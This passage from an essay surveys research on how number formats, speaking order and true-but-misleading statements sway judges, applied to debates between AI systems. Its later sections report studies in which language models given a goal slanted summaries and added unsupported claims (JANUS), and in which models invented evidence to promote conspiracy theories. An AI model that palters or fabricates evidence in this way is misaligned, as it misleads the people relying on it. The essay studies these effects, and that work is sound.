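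The size of the denominator can matter even when both figures are counts. Yamagishi (1997) gave people death rates for well-known causes of death, either per 100 people or per 10,000, and asked how risky each cause was. People rated cancer as riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 out of 10,000 than when they read that it kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice the first. *Frequency or total number*, a paper on reports of Covid-19 cases, uses the term denominator neglect for the general tendency to attend to the upper number in a ratio and neglect the lower one. It also considers the total number of cases, which has no denominator. For the screening model, the total would be 2,400 missed patients a year.

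The popular "1 in X" format seems to make risks look larger. People generally judge "1 in 12" to be a greater risk than "3 in 36", although the two are equal and "3 in 36" has the larger numerator. A pooled analysis of 11 comparisons with 1,131 people found an average effect of 0.42 standard deviations, smaller than the first experiments had suggested but clearly above zero. *"1-in-X" bias* (Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon, 2018) reports that the format makes people overestimate health risks, so the difference doesn't arise only because people underestimate risks written like "3 in 36". *Ratio format shapes health decisions* (Sirota and Juanchich) extends the finding to decisions, and Pighin and colleagues (2023) cite effects on what people say they would do.

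Nobody has explained the effect convincingly. Savadori (2025) tested whether it arises because "1 in 12" makes people think of a particular person, perhaps themselves, and feel for that person. The effect appeared in each of several tests, including when people were asked to take a patient's perspective, but there was no sign that empathy caused it.

These results make it hard to say which format a debater should use to make the new model's misses look serious. "12 in 10,000" has the larger numerator, but people overestimate risks written as "1 in X", such as "1 in 833". No experiment here compares those two, and the effects were found mostly with much larger risks. The "1 in X" format also makes the new model harder to compare with the present system, whose rate becomes "1 in 1,250", because a reader has to remember that the larger number means the smaller risk.

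### Relative and absolute risk

Relative risk compares two rates by division, and absolute risk compares them by subtraction. The new model misses 50% more patients than the current system, or 4 more per 10,000.

In 1995, British regulators warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of a dangerous blood clot. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000 (Gigerenzer et al., 2007). Many women stopped taking the pill, and there were an estimated 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. The warning was accurate, but an absolute figure would have made it easier to see that pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than the pills did.

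In a 2011 Cochrane review of experiments with patients and health professionals, Akl and colleagues found that people judged a treatment's benefit to be about 0.4 standard deviations larger when it was presented as a relative reduction in risk rather than an absolute one. The relative figure was also more persuasive, by about 0.7 standard deviations. People understood the two formats about equally well when tested, so a judge who can correctly answer questions about a relative risk may still give it too much weight.

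The courts have a version of this problem. Forensic evaluators can report the result of Static-99R, a test of the risk that a sexual offender will reoffend, as a category such as "high", as a comparison with other offenders, or as the share of similar offenders who reoffended within five years. Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* describes an experiment by Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues (2014), who gave people reporting for jury duty the same score in one of these forms. The jurors' view of the offender depended on the form. (Jurors' reactions to DNA evidence also depend on how an expert words the match.)

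A ratio is sometimes fairer than an absolute figure. Suppose again that 60 of every 10,000 patients have the illness, and that the hospital moves the screening model to a clinic where 600 do. If the model and the present system miss the same shares of sick patients as before, the gap in missed cases grows from 4 per 10,000 patients to 40. "50% more missed cases" is still true in the new clinic, but "4 more per 10,000" now understates the gap tenfold. A debater can therefore have a good reason to choose the ratio, and a judge who knows only that ratios exaggerate might dismiss it too quickly.

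### Numerate judges and expert judges

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities and proportions. It seems an obvious defence, because school arithmetic is enough to convert any of these formats into another. In *Numeracy and Decision Making*, Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues (2006) gave people a short test of such arithmetic, divided them into a more and a less numerate group, and compared how presentation affected the two groups.

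More numerate people were usually less influenced by wording and number format. When rating students' work, they were less affected by whether a mark appeared as "74% correct" or "26% incorrect". They also judged a psychiatric patient about equally dangerous whether they read "10 out of 100" or "10%", while less numerate people judged the patient more dangerous when they read "10 out of 100". In another experiment, people could win money by drawing a coloured jellybean from one of two bowls. One bowl held 9 coloured beans out of 100, and the other held 1 out of 10. The smaller bowl offered the better chance, at 10% against 9%, but 33% of the less numerate chose the larger bowl, compared with 5% of the more numerate.

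The last experiment reversed the pattern. Some people rated the attractiveness of a bet with 7 chances in 36 of winning $9 and otherwise nothing. Others rated the same bet, except that those who didn't win would lose 5 cents. The second bet is worse, but the more numerate rated it as more attractive, while the less numerate rated the two about the same. Peters and colleagues think that numerate people compare numbers more readily and get a stronger feeling from the comparison. Nine dollars is hard to evaluate on its own, but it looks very good next to a possible loss of 5 cents. If that is right, a debater facing a numerate judge might benefit from admitting a tiny drawback, because it gives the judge something small to compare the benefit with.

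These were fairly small studies of students, and numeracy doesn't protect people from every effect in this section. In the pooled experiments on "1 in X", it made no difference to the effect. Kühberger concludes that it plays little part in gain and loss framing either. This makes some sense, because a judge can use arithmetic to see that 10% is more than 9%, but not to decide whether a certain loss of 400 lives is better or worse than a gamble with the same average.

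Expertise in the subject offers even less assurance. The clinicians in the study by Slovic and colleagues assess violence for a living, and the physicians who changed their minds about surgery were choosing a treatment for cancer. Experts can also get the arithmetic wrong. In a study published in 1998, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Ebert sent a client at low risk of HIV to 20 counsellors in Germany, and 15 of them told him that a positive test would make it 99.9% or 100% certain that he was infected. One counsellor estimated that 0.1% of such men are infected, that the test detects 99.9% of infections, and that it gives a false positive for 0.1% of uninfected men. By those figures, about one man in 1,000 is infected and tests positive, and about one of the other 999 also tests positive, so a man who tests positive has about a 50% chance of being infected.

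Most of the experts in the other studies read short invented cases with nothing at stake, and fewer than a third of the clinicians Slovic and colleagues contacted replied. Real decisions allow more time and usually more information, but they also give experts more to attend to. It isn't obvious whether the added time and information matter more than the added demands on attention.

### How much a number stands out

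So far each effect has had its own explanation. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2015), in *Salience Theory of Judicial Decisions*, offer a single formula for several of them. Their idea is that people notice a feature of an option when it differs a lot, in proportion, from what is normal in the situation, and then give that feature too much weight. For positive quantities, they measure the salience of a figure *x* as

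|*x* − *m*| / (*x* + *m*),

where *m* is the average of that feature across the options. The result runs from 0, when the figure is average, to 1, when the figure is zero and the average isn't.

For the screening model, the figures come out as follows.

| Wording | New model | Present system | Average | Salience of the new model's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed per 10,000 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 2 / 22 ≈ 0.09 |
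| Missed per year | 2,400 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 400 / 4,400 ≈ 0.09 |
| Percentage missed | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 / 0.22 ≈ 0.09 |
| Percentage handled correctly | 99.88 | 99.92 | 99.90 | 0.02 / 199.78 ≈ 0.0001 |

The difference between the two systems is the same in every row, but it stands out about 900 times as much when the debaters talk about misses as when they talk about successes.

That doesn't mean it affects the ruling 900 times as much. In this model, the weights depend on which feature of an option is the most salient. Suppose the new system returns results in 24 hours and the present one in 30. The average is 27, so the salience of the new system's speed is 3 / 51, or about 0.06. Misses are therefore more salient than speed in the first three rows, and speed is more salient in the last. The model then reduces the weight of the less salient feature by multiplying it by δ, which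 is smaller for people who are more affected by salience. If a judge would otherwise weigh the two features equally and δ is 0.5, the more salient one gets two-thirds of the total weight. Changing the wording from misses to successes would therefore reduce the weight of the misses from two-thirds to one-third.

The model also predicts when wording shouldn't matter. If the new system returned results in 8 hours instead of 24, the salience of its speed would be 11 / 27, or about 0.41. Speed would stand out more than misses in every row, so the debater arguing against release would gain nothing by talking about misses.

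The same formula can reproduce the disease problem. When people think about lives saved, the gamble's worst result is 0 against a certain 200. These average 100, which gives a salience of 1. Its best result, 600 against 200, has a salience of 0.2. The chance of saving nobody stands out, so people avoid the gamble. When they think about deaths, the chance that nobody dies stands out, and the gamble looks attractive. Bordalo and colleagues explain an experiment in which law students advised clients in a lawsuit the same way. Among students representing a plaintiff, who could accept a $200,000 settlement or take an even chance of $400,000, 77% advised settling. Among those representing a defendant, who could pay $200,000 to settle or face an even chance of paying $400,000, 31% did.

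The salience formula depends only on proportions, so it gives the first three rows of the table the same salience and can't explain why "20 out of 100" frightens clinicians more than "20%", or why denominators matter. It assumes the judge uses the numbers as worded, without converting successes to misses, and it doesn't predict which wording a judge will use after hearing both. Bordalo and colleagues also measure every feature in dollars, but there is no agreed way to convert between missed illnesses and hours. The values 0.09 and 0.0001 are better read as a guide to what a judge will notice than as a forecast of the verdict.

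Bordalo and colleagues apply their salience account to judges in court, reinterpreting existing experiments rather than running new ones on judges. In one experiment, from Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), federal magistrate judges read about a man who lost the use of his legs when a delivery truck with faulty brakes hit him. Some judges also read that the company wanted the case dismissed because the claim was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that court. Almost all of them rejected this hopeless argument, but they went on to award an average of $882,000, compared with $1.25 million from judges who hadn't seen it. In the salience account, the mention of $75,000 lowered the amount that seemed normal, so any realistic award stood out as large. Guthrie and colleagues thought it had led the judges to consider reasons why the damages might be small. The experiment fits both explanations,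 and Bordalo and colleagues say the evidence suggests theirs is right but doesn't prove it.

The average in the formula can include options that nobody is proposing, as long as somebody has mentioned them. In another experiment that Bordalo and colleagues discuss, students advised a client who had two settlement offers, and half recommended the one that included $45,000 in damages. When the students also saw a third offer that was clearly worse than that one, 76% recommended the offer with the $45,000. The debater who favours release could try something similar by mentioning a screening system at another hospital that misses 16 patients per 10,000. The average of the three systems would then be 12, which equals the new model's figure, so the salience of the new model's misses would fall from 0.09 to zero.

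## Does it help to speak first or last?

Even when two debaters agree on every number and how to write it, one of them has to come first. The judge reads one speech before the other even if software prints them side by side.

Psychologists call it primacy when earlier information influences a judgment more, and recency when later information does. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that the same terms describe memory, because people remember the start and end of a sequence better than the middle. Memory may be one reason order affects judgment. An early argument can also affect how the judge reads everything after it, and a late one can seem stronger because it contradicts what the judge has just come to believe.

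### The belief-adjustment model

In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a model based on the last of these ideas. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* gives a general form for such models, in which a person's new belief is the old belief plus a weight times the strength of the new evidence, measured from a reference point. The reference point is zero if the person only sorts evidence into for and against.

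Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) write in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* that the more strongly people believe something, the more a contrary item lowers their belief and the less a supporting item raises it. If the belief is *S*, on a scale from 0 to 1, an argument in favour has a weight of 1 − *S* and an argument against has a weight of *S*. Each weight is also multiplied by the person's sensitivity to that kind of argument, which is 1 for somebody fully sensitive.

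Suppose a fully sensitive judge starts at 0.5 on whether the screening model's extra misses should block its release. The judge then hears one argument for blocking and one against, each with a strength of 0.4.

| Order | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.70 | 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.42 |
| Against, then for | 0.50 − 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.58 |

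The last speaker has an advantage. The first argument moves the judge's belief away from the middle, which leaves the second argument more room to move it back. A judge who followed Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, would reach the same belief from the same two pieces of evidence in either order.

The gap between the two results is 0.16, which is 0.4 × 0.4. For a fully sensitive judge, the gap always equals the product of the two strengths, wherever the judge started. Order therefore matters much only when both arguments are strong. With two arguments of strength 0.8, the judge ends at 0.18 or 0.82, depending on the order. Further rounds also widen the gap. If each side makes three arguments of strength 0.4 in alternation, the judge ends at about 0.38 or 0.62.

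When all the evidence points the same way, the model predicts no order effect. Two arguments for blocking release, with strengths of 0.4 and 0.2, take the judge from 0.5 to 0.76 whichever comes first. Under the model, then, a critic gains nothing by reordering a list of flaws, while a debater has a clear reason to speak last. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model and found a recency effect when the evidence conflicted, and a larger one when the conflicting items were further apart in value. The effect remained after training meant to help people understand the task.

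All this assumes that the judge revises the belief after every argument. Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy when people give a single judgment at the end of a short, simple sequence, because the first item becomes the starting point and people adjust too little for the rest. They expected recency for complicated material, even with a single judgment, because people can't hold everything in mind and revise as they go instead. A long sequence favours primacy again, since people grow less sensitive to new items.

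These conditions make the model hard to refute. Nobody has drawn a sharp line between simple and complex material, so a researcher who finds an effect the model did not predict can usually say that the material was misclassified.

### The last word in a mock trial

Legal systems differ on who speaks last. In American federal criminal trials, the prosecution argues, the defence replies, and the prosecution gets a final rebuttal. German law gives the defendant the last word. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) tested whether the order could affect verdicts, although it varied the order of the evidence rather than the closing speeches.

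Their participants read about an employee accused of stealing from a company's safe. They saw twelve pieces of information, once each, and could not go back. In the second of two experiments, 332 people saw either the incriminating evidence first, the exonerating evidence first, or the two kinds mixed. Compared with the mixed order, the conviction rate was roughly 10 percentage points lower when the exonerating evidence came last and almost 15 points higher when the incriminating evidence came last. The first experiment, with 221 people, showed a difference in the same direction, but for verdicts it was small enough to be chance.

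About half the participants also had to say halfway through which way they were leaning. About 60% of those who had seen only incriminating evidence leaned towards conviction, compared with about 12% of those who had seen only exonerating evidence. By the end, the order had reversed, and Engel and colleagues estimate final conviction rates of 33% for the first group and 58% for the second. The belief-adjustment model produces the same kind of reversal, going from 0.70 to 0.42 when the incriminating evidence comes first and from 0.30 to 0.58 when the exonerating evidence does.

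The recency effect did not bring people closer to the truth. Engel and colleagues chose a version of the case in which the evidence, combined by Bayes' rule, made guilt more than 99.9% likely. People who saw the exonerating evidence last gave the lowest estimates of guilt.

The effect of order can depend on how judges report their opinions. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) gave 159 people a case with four pieces of evidence for each side, loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British solicitor wrongly convicted of killing her two baby sons. Some people gave a probability of guilt after every piece. Their final estimates averaged 67% when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% when the defence's did, and their verdicts differed too. Others saw each side's four pieces together and gave a probability after each set. For them, the order made no detectable difference.

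In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's all at once. They put guilt at 61% when the prosecution came last and 55% when the defence did. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency comes from judging the later evidence piece by piece, not from its position alone. That may be right, but with fewer than 50 people per group, the results also fit a real gap of up to about 15 points between the two orders.

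The people who judged piece by piece were not obviously irrational. Qiao and Lagnado asked them how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent, then used Bayes' rule to calculate what they should conclude. At each stage, the average answer was close to the calculated one. Bayes' rule gives the same result whatever order the evidence comes in, so the order effect arose either because many small departures from the rule added up or because people thought the same evidence was stronger when they saw it later. If they thought later evidence was stronger, checking a judge's arithmetic would not reveal the problem.

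Professional experience doesn't seem to protect people from order effects. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, gave summaries of real Polish criminal cases to judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and lay people. They found a recency effect, in which later information had more influence, and no sign that any professional group was less prone to it. Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts, in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, found that order affected experienced tax professionals' assessments of ambiguous tax treatments, but the client's preferences did not. Inexperienced professionals were swayed by the client's preferences but not by order, so experience may protect people from client influence but not from order effects.

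Language models also show the effect. For *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (2026), Bessis, Wills and colleagues translated the Polish cases into English and gave them to two OpenAI models. Both rated guilt higher when the incriminating evidence came last, though the effect was smaller in the newer model, GPT-5.2, than in GPT-4o or the 120 people in the original study. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced the effect but didn't remove it, while GPT-5.2 showed a larger effect, by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, when told to be ready to justify its rating.

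### Conflicting results

The size of the order effect varies widely. Qiao and Lagnado found a gap of 19 points, but Wojciechowski and colleagues cite an experiment by McKenzie and colleagues in which a strong prosecution case and a weak defence produced a probability of guilt of 72% in one order and 75% in the other. The belief-adjustment model can explain this small gap because it predicts little effect when one side is weak.

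In *Law and order effects*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues expected a primacy effect among 407 law students but found a recency effect, and only in ratings of how likely the suspect was to be guilty. The students' conviction rates did not depend on the order. Evidently, a judge can become somewhat more confident without changing the ruling.

Some experiments find primacy. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, argued that earlier studies were too unlike a courtroom. When he kept the structure of a criminal trial and varied the order of witnesses and testimony, the evidence that came first had more influence. This makes it harder to apply the simpler experiments to real proceedings. Later studies with more realistic material, including the Polish cases, still found recency, but they used written summaries rather than whole trials.

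Researchers also disagree about whether asking people for an interim opinion changes the order effect. Bessis and colleagues report that in the Polish study, people who rated guilt halfway through were more affected by the evidence that came last. In Engel and colleagues' experiments, asking people which way they were leaning did not change the order effect. Heard, Rakow and Foulsham (2018) found no order effect in a medical task where an earlier study had found recency among family doctors. They suggested that the results might differ partly because doctors in the earlier study had to give an initial judgment.

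Engel and colleagues review two older experiments that are especially relevant to debate. In 1962 Insko varied whether each side's statement addressed the other side's evidence. Whether it came first or second, a statement gained when it answered the opposing evidence and the other statement did not. Some of the apparent advantage of position may therefore come from rebuttal, which an early speaker can sometimes achieve by raising an objection before the opponent does.

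In 1990 Kassin and colleagues placed one side's explanation either before or after an ambiguous piece of evidence. People who enjoy effortful thinking were more influenced when the explanation came first, and people who don't were more influenced when it came after the evidence. A debater who knew nothing about the judge would therefore have trouble deciding when to give the explanation.

Speaking last probably helps more than speaking first when strong arguments conflict and the judge reports a belief after each one. Debate experiments partly meet these conditions. The judges in Michael and colleagues' debates revised their probabilities after every round, but each round contained a speech from both sides. That is closer to Engel and colleagues' mixed order than to hearing one full case and then the other, so it should limit the advantage of speaking last.

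In most of these experiments, people decide whether somebody committed a crime, which is a question of fact. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) comes nearer to a ruling on importance, because the facts were agreed and people judged how reasonable the act was. In two versions of a story, starving sailors killed and ate one of the crew, chosen by a fair process in one version and an unfair process in the other. People judged the unfair version more harshly if they had read the fair one first, but the order hardly changed their judgments of the fair version. This effect comes from the order of cases, not speakers, so it could affect a person who rules on one flaw after another even if every debate were perfectly balanced.

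### Simultaneous speeches and swapped orders

In a sequential debate between AI systems, the second debater reads the first one's speech before answering it and gives the final speech, which nobody can answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, held such debates between four language models, with a weaker model as judge, on 145 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas. In five of the six pairings of models, the second debater won far more often than chance would explain.

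That result probably overstates the effect of order. The first debater chose its side after reading a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to conflict with the model's earlier opinion. It often chose the side that would suit such a judge, but the actual judge was told to be objective and did not play that character. The first debater's choice often left the second with the side the models had originally favoured, and Carro and colleagues found elsewhere in the study that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold.

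When debaters write simultaneously, the second debater can't tailor each speech to the one the opponent has just made. Researchers can also swap the order in which the judge reads the speeches. In a sequential debate, a reply makes no sense before the speech it answers, so researchers have to run a new debate with the roles reversed. In Carro and colleagues' simultaneous debates, the judge ruled on each exchange in both orders. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used the same method to prepare 200 debates from 100 pairs of statements, although each participant judged only one debate.

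Choosing at random who goes first achieves approximately the same balance without the extra verdicts. With either method, neither answer benefits from its position on average. In training, this turns a consistent advantage for one side into noise that largely cancels out over thousands of verdicts.

Having each side speak last equally often does not remove the effect of order on individual verdicts. Suppose a judge rules on 1,000 debates like the worked example and blocks release whenever their final belief is above 0.5. If the side that wants to block release speaks last in half of them, it wins those 500 and loses the other 500, so order decides every case even though the totals look fair.

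A hospital that has a debate about a screening model judged once gets a verdict for only one speaking order. It could show the debate to two people in opposite orders. If they agree, the order probably didn't decide the ruling, but if they disagree, the cause may be the order or a difference between the two people. A language model can judge the debate in both orders with no memory of the other reading, which a person can't do. If the language model's ruling changes, the hospital knows that the order made the difference, but not which ruling to trust.

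## Can a case made only of true statements mislead?

A debater can choose the example, the number format and the order of points in a single speech without saying anything false. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as actively using true statements to create a false impression. Suppose a used car failed to start twice last year, and a buyer asks whether it has ever had problems. The seller replies that it drives very smoothly and started without trouble last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. Both statements are true, but the buyer will probably conclude that the car is reliable. A seller who claimed that the car had never had problems would be lying, and one who kept quiet while the buyer assumed this would be misleading by omission.

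The debater who favours releasing the hospital's screening model could do the same. If the judge asks whether the model misses more patients than the current system, the debater can reply that it handles 99.88% of patients correctly and returns results six hours sooner. A judge who takes that as a "no" now has a false factual belief about whether the model misses more patients.

Once the judge has both miss rates, the debater can't create that false belief, but may still be able to make the extra misses seem unimportant. This is harder to call misleading, because nobody has a correct ruling to compare with the judge's.

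### A true answer in a negotiation

Rogers and colleagues tested paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, in face-to-face negotiations with 80 students. Each student played the owner of land worth $36–44 million to a buyer who wanted to build ordinary housing and more than $60 million to one who wanted commercial development. The students earned more if they sold at a higher price. The buyers, who worked for the researchers, all planned commercial development. The researchers had prompted the students to ask about the buyers' plans. When they did, some buyers told the truth, some claimed to be planning housing, and others paltered with an answer that began, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

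| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Lowest price sellers would accept, on average |
|---|---|---|
| True | 92% | $53.6 million |
| True but misleading | 8% | $46.5 million |
| False | 3% | $45.2 million |

The misleading truth lowered the price about 85% as much as the lie did, and chance could easily explain the difference. The sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until they learned of the buyer's real plan. Afterwards, they rated the buyers who had misled them with true statements 3.0 out of 7 for honesty, the liars 2.3, and those who had told the truth 6.0.

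A judge might learn to distrust a debater who misleads with true statements, but only after finding out that it happened. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with AI advisers. When nobody told them the correct answers, an adviser that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that always argued for the right answer persuaded them 38% of the time. The first adviser defended false answers, so the experiment didn't test misleading with true statements. But it suggests that people need feedback to recognise a bad adviser, and judges rarely get feedback on their rulings about importance.

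Francesca Gino, a co-author of *Artful Paltering*, has faced allegations of data fabrication in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* is a public record of who collected the data for each study in the paper. In it, three of her four co-authors report that she helped collect data only for a survey of 184 executives, and the fourth didn't know. If the three are right, the negotiation experiment doesn't depend on her data.

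In the survey, 52% of the executives said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, while 21% said they told outright lies in at least some. In an experiment, 550 people could improve their chance of a bonus by misleading a buyer. When the misleading message was true, 71% did so, compared with 55% when it was false, even though the false message gave them a better chance of the bonus. A rule against false statements would stop some people from misleading others, but many would be willing to do it with true statements.

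The sellers in the negotiation were wrong about a fact, and they set a price that made sense given what they believed. They also heard only one side, and an opponent who knew the buyer's plan could have corrected them in a sentence.

### Six facts, summarised twice

A speaker can slant a case in at least five ways without saying anything false. A debater arguing for the screening model could leave out the current system's miss rate, spend most of the speech on the faster results, or put those results first. The debater could also replace "12 in 10,000" with "a small number", or say "just 12 in 10,000".

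In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) measured all five in AI systems. They prepared 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as a family choosing health insurance. Each scenario has six facts, three for one choice and three against it. Twelve model configurations, which included some models both with and without extended reasoning, summarised each scenario's facts twice. The neutral instructions called for a concise summary to support the decision. The other instructions gave the model a job at an organisation with a goal, such as enrolling more families in the plan. Those instructions neither told the model to deceive anyone nor explained how to pursue the goal.

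JANUS scores both summaries and subtracts the neutral summary's score from the other's. A positive difference means a shift towards the goal or, for precision, a loss of numbers.

| What JANUS measures | How it scores a summary | Average shift across the 12 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Share of favourable facts included, minus the share of unfavourable ones | 0.006 |
| Emphasis | Text about favourable facts minus text about unfavourable ones, divided by the total | 0.056 |
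| Order | Share of pairs in which the favourable fact comes before the unfavourable one | 0.106 |
| Loss of precision | Share of the numbers in the facts that the summary leaves out | 0.016 |
| Choice of words | Average over all mentions, with 1 for wording that favours the goal, 0 for neutral wording and −1 for wording against it | 0.202 |

Even when given a goal, the models included 98.5% of the unfavourable facts, compared with 99.6% in the neutral summaries. A judge who checked their summaries against a list of required facts would usually have found nothing missing.

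The models changed both the order of the facts and their wording. The order shift of 0.106 means that a favourable fact came before an unfavourable one about 11 percentage points more often. The wording shift is equivalent to one mention in five changing from neutral to favourable. The wording shift was statistically significant for all 12 configurations, and the order shift was significant for 11. The change in emphasis was less consistent and fairly small, equivalent to the favourable facts' share of the text rising from 50% to about 53%.

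Extended reasoning made the overall shift larger for some models and smaller for others. Shifts were largest in scenarios about the media, workplaces and finance, and close to zero for most models in legal ones. Giannouris and colleagues also told two small models not to soften or amplify any fact, which cut the shift in wording by almost two-thirds.

In one example from JANUS, a health plan limits a family's own spending to $8,900 a year and doesn't cover care outside its network except in some emergencies. With the goal of enrolling families, the model wrote that the limit was "just $8,900" and listed the restriction on outside care under the heading "Emergency safety net". It also claimed that the restriction kept premiums low, which none of the six facts it received supported. So the summaries in JANUS don't always contain only true statements. The scoring measures how a model treats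 the facts it receives and isn't designed to catch claims the model adds.

The neutral summary in this example was not entirely neutral either, because it called the spending limit high and the family's costs unpredictable. JANUS measures the distance between the two summaries, not how far either is from the right weighting of the facts, and people may not agree on the right weighting for a decision like this one. A large shift shows that the goal changed the presentation, but some of the shift may come from a neutral summary that was too negative.

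Giannouris and colleagues asked two people to compare 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair was goal-driven. The two picked the goal-driven summary as giving a better impression than the evidence warranted in 56% of judgments on the 25 pairs with the highest JANUS scores, and in 14% on the 25 with the lowest. This is some evidence that the scores capture what people mean by misleading. But both people had all six facts in front of them and were judging how fair each summary was. The study did not measure whether the summaries changed anybody's decision, so we can't infer from it how many ordinary readers they would sway.

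### Conspiracy theories and accurate arguments

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Those who answered between 25 and 75 then exchanged messages with an AI model instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and rated their confidence again.

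The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the third, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed the model to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Model and instructions | Change in belief after arguments for the theory | Change after arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards, with permission to invent evidence | +13.6 | −12.1 |
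| Standard GPT-4o, with permission to invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When the model could make things up, it promoted the theories about as well as it debunked them. In these first two experiments, people rated it as no more biased when it argued for a theory than when it argued against one. The accuracy rule greatly weakened the arguments for the theories but had little effect on the arguments against them.

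Part of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6 came from conversations in which the model didn't argue its assigned side. This happened in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was told to promote a theory. It often started by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. When the model did promote the theory, its effect was roughly 8 points, or 64% of its effect in the second experiment. Costello and colleagues also compared these conversations with debunking conversations about theories that the model would have promoted if instructed. Debunking moved belief about 3 points further, so the truth had a small advantage when the model argued the side it was assigned.

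An AI system with web access scored each factual claim from 0 to 100, and Costello and colleagues counted scores below 40 as false. A claim that scored 45 didn't count as false, although few people would call it accurate. By this standard, 5.9% of the claims in favour of the theories were false in the third experiment, compared with 22.8% in the second. A conversation in the third experiment contained about 12 checkable claims, so many people probably still read at least one false one.

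The remaining false claims probably don't explain the whole effect. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguments for a theory raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The first two figures are not far below the overall averages, and the third is slightly above. But accuracy was not randomly assigned, and some theories have more true facts to cite than others. The accuracy rule also reduced the model's effect by more than a third, even when the model kept to its side. The rule may have made the model more cautious as well as more accurate, so we can't tell from the experiment exactly how much the invented claims added to the effect.

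Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to paltering. A model that can't invent evidence can still pick suggestive facts, leave out context, or place true claims side by side so that they imply something false. The researchers distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion it supports, and suggest that the two may be only weakly related. Their fact-checking system classed 91% of participants' theories as false, so a rise in belief usually meant that accurate claims had made someone's overall view less accurate. Source-checking in AI debates, such as using software to verify quotations, protects only local truth.

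The comparison between the second and third experiments has some weaknesses. Costello and colleagues recruited the two groups separately, and the people in the third were about 11 years younger on average, though age was not reliably related to how easily people changed their minds. They preregistered the second experiment but not the third, whose results they label exploratory, though it repeated the earlier design with only the instructions changed.

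After the conversations that promoted a theory, participants had another in which an AI model rebutted the false claims. In the first two experiments, this reduced belief in the theory to below its starting level. A reply to a palter must instead supply the missing context, because a palter contains no false claim to rebut.

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues tested four newer models, again allowing them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. False claims made up 41% of Claude's supporting claims and more than 80% of Grok's and Gemini's, so the most persuasive of the three also had the smallest share of false claims. The models differ in many other ways, and the researchers didn't give them the accuracy rule,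 so we don't know how persuasive they would be using only true statements.

These participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. After arguments against the theory, the share who would publicly post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After arguments for it from the three willing models, the share rose by 4 to 9 points, and each rise was small enough to be due to chance. People evidently hesitate to publicly endorse a view they have only just found more plausible. A hospital official who has to sign a ruling might hesitate too, but a paid rater whose verdicts go into a training set has less reason to.

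### Clinicians who changed their answers

A medical decision more often requires someone to weigh facts than a judgment about whether a conspiracy theory is true does. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) looked for harm from the way models present information for medical decisions. They call it rhetorical misalignment when a model's way of presenting information leads to a worse decision than a rational person would make with the same information.

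In one study, 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered questions from the United States medical licensing exam, read an AI model's analysis of each question, and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Averaged across the eight models, 2.8% of responses changed from right to wrong.

One of those changes involved a patient with earwax who reported hearing well. A participant had chosen the correct answer but changed it after the AI analysis raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss. The participant had to decide how much weight to give a remote possibility, which is similar to ruling on importance.

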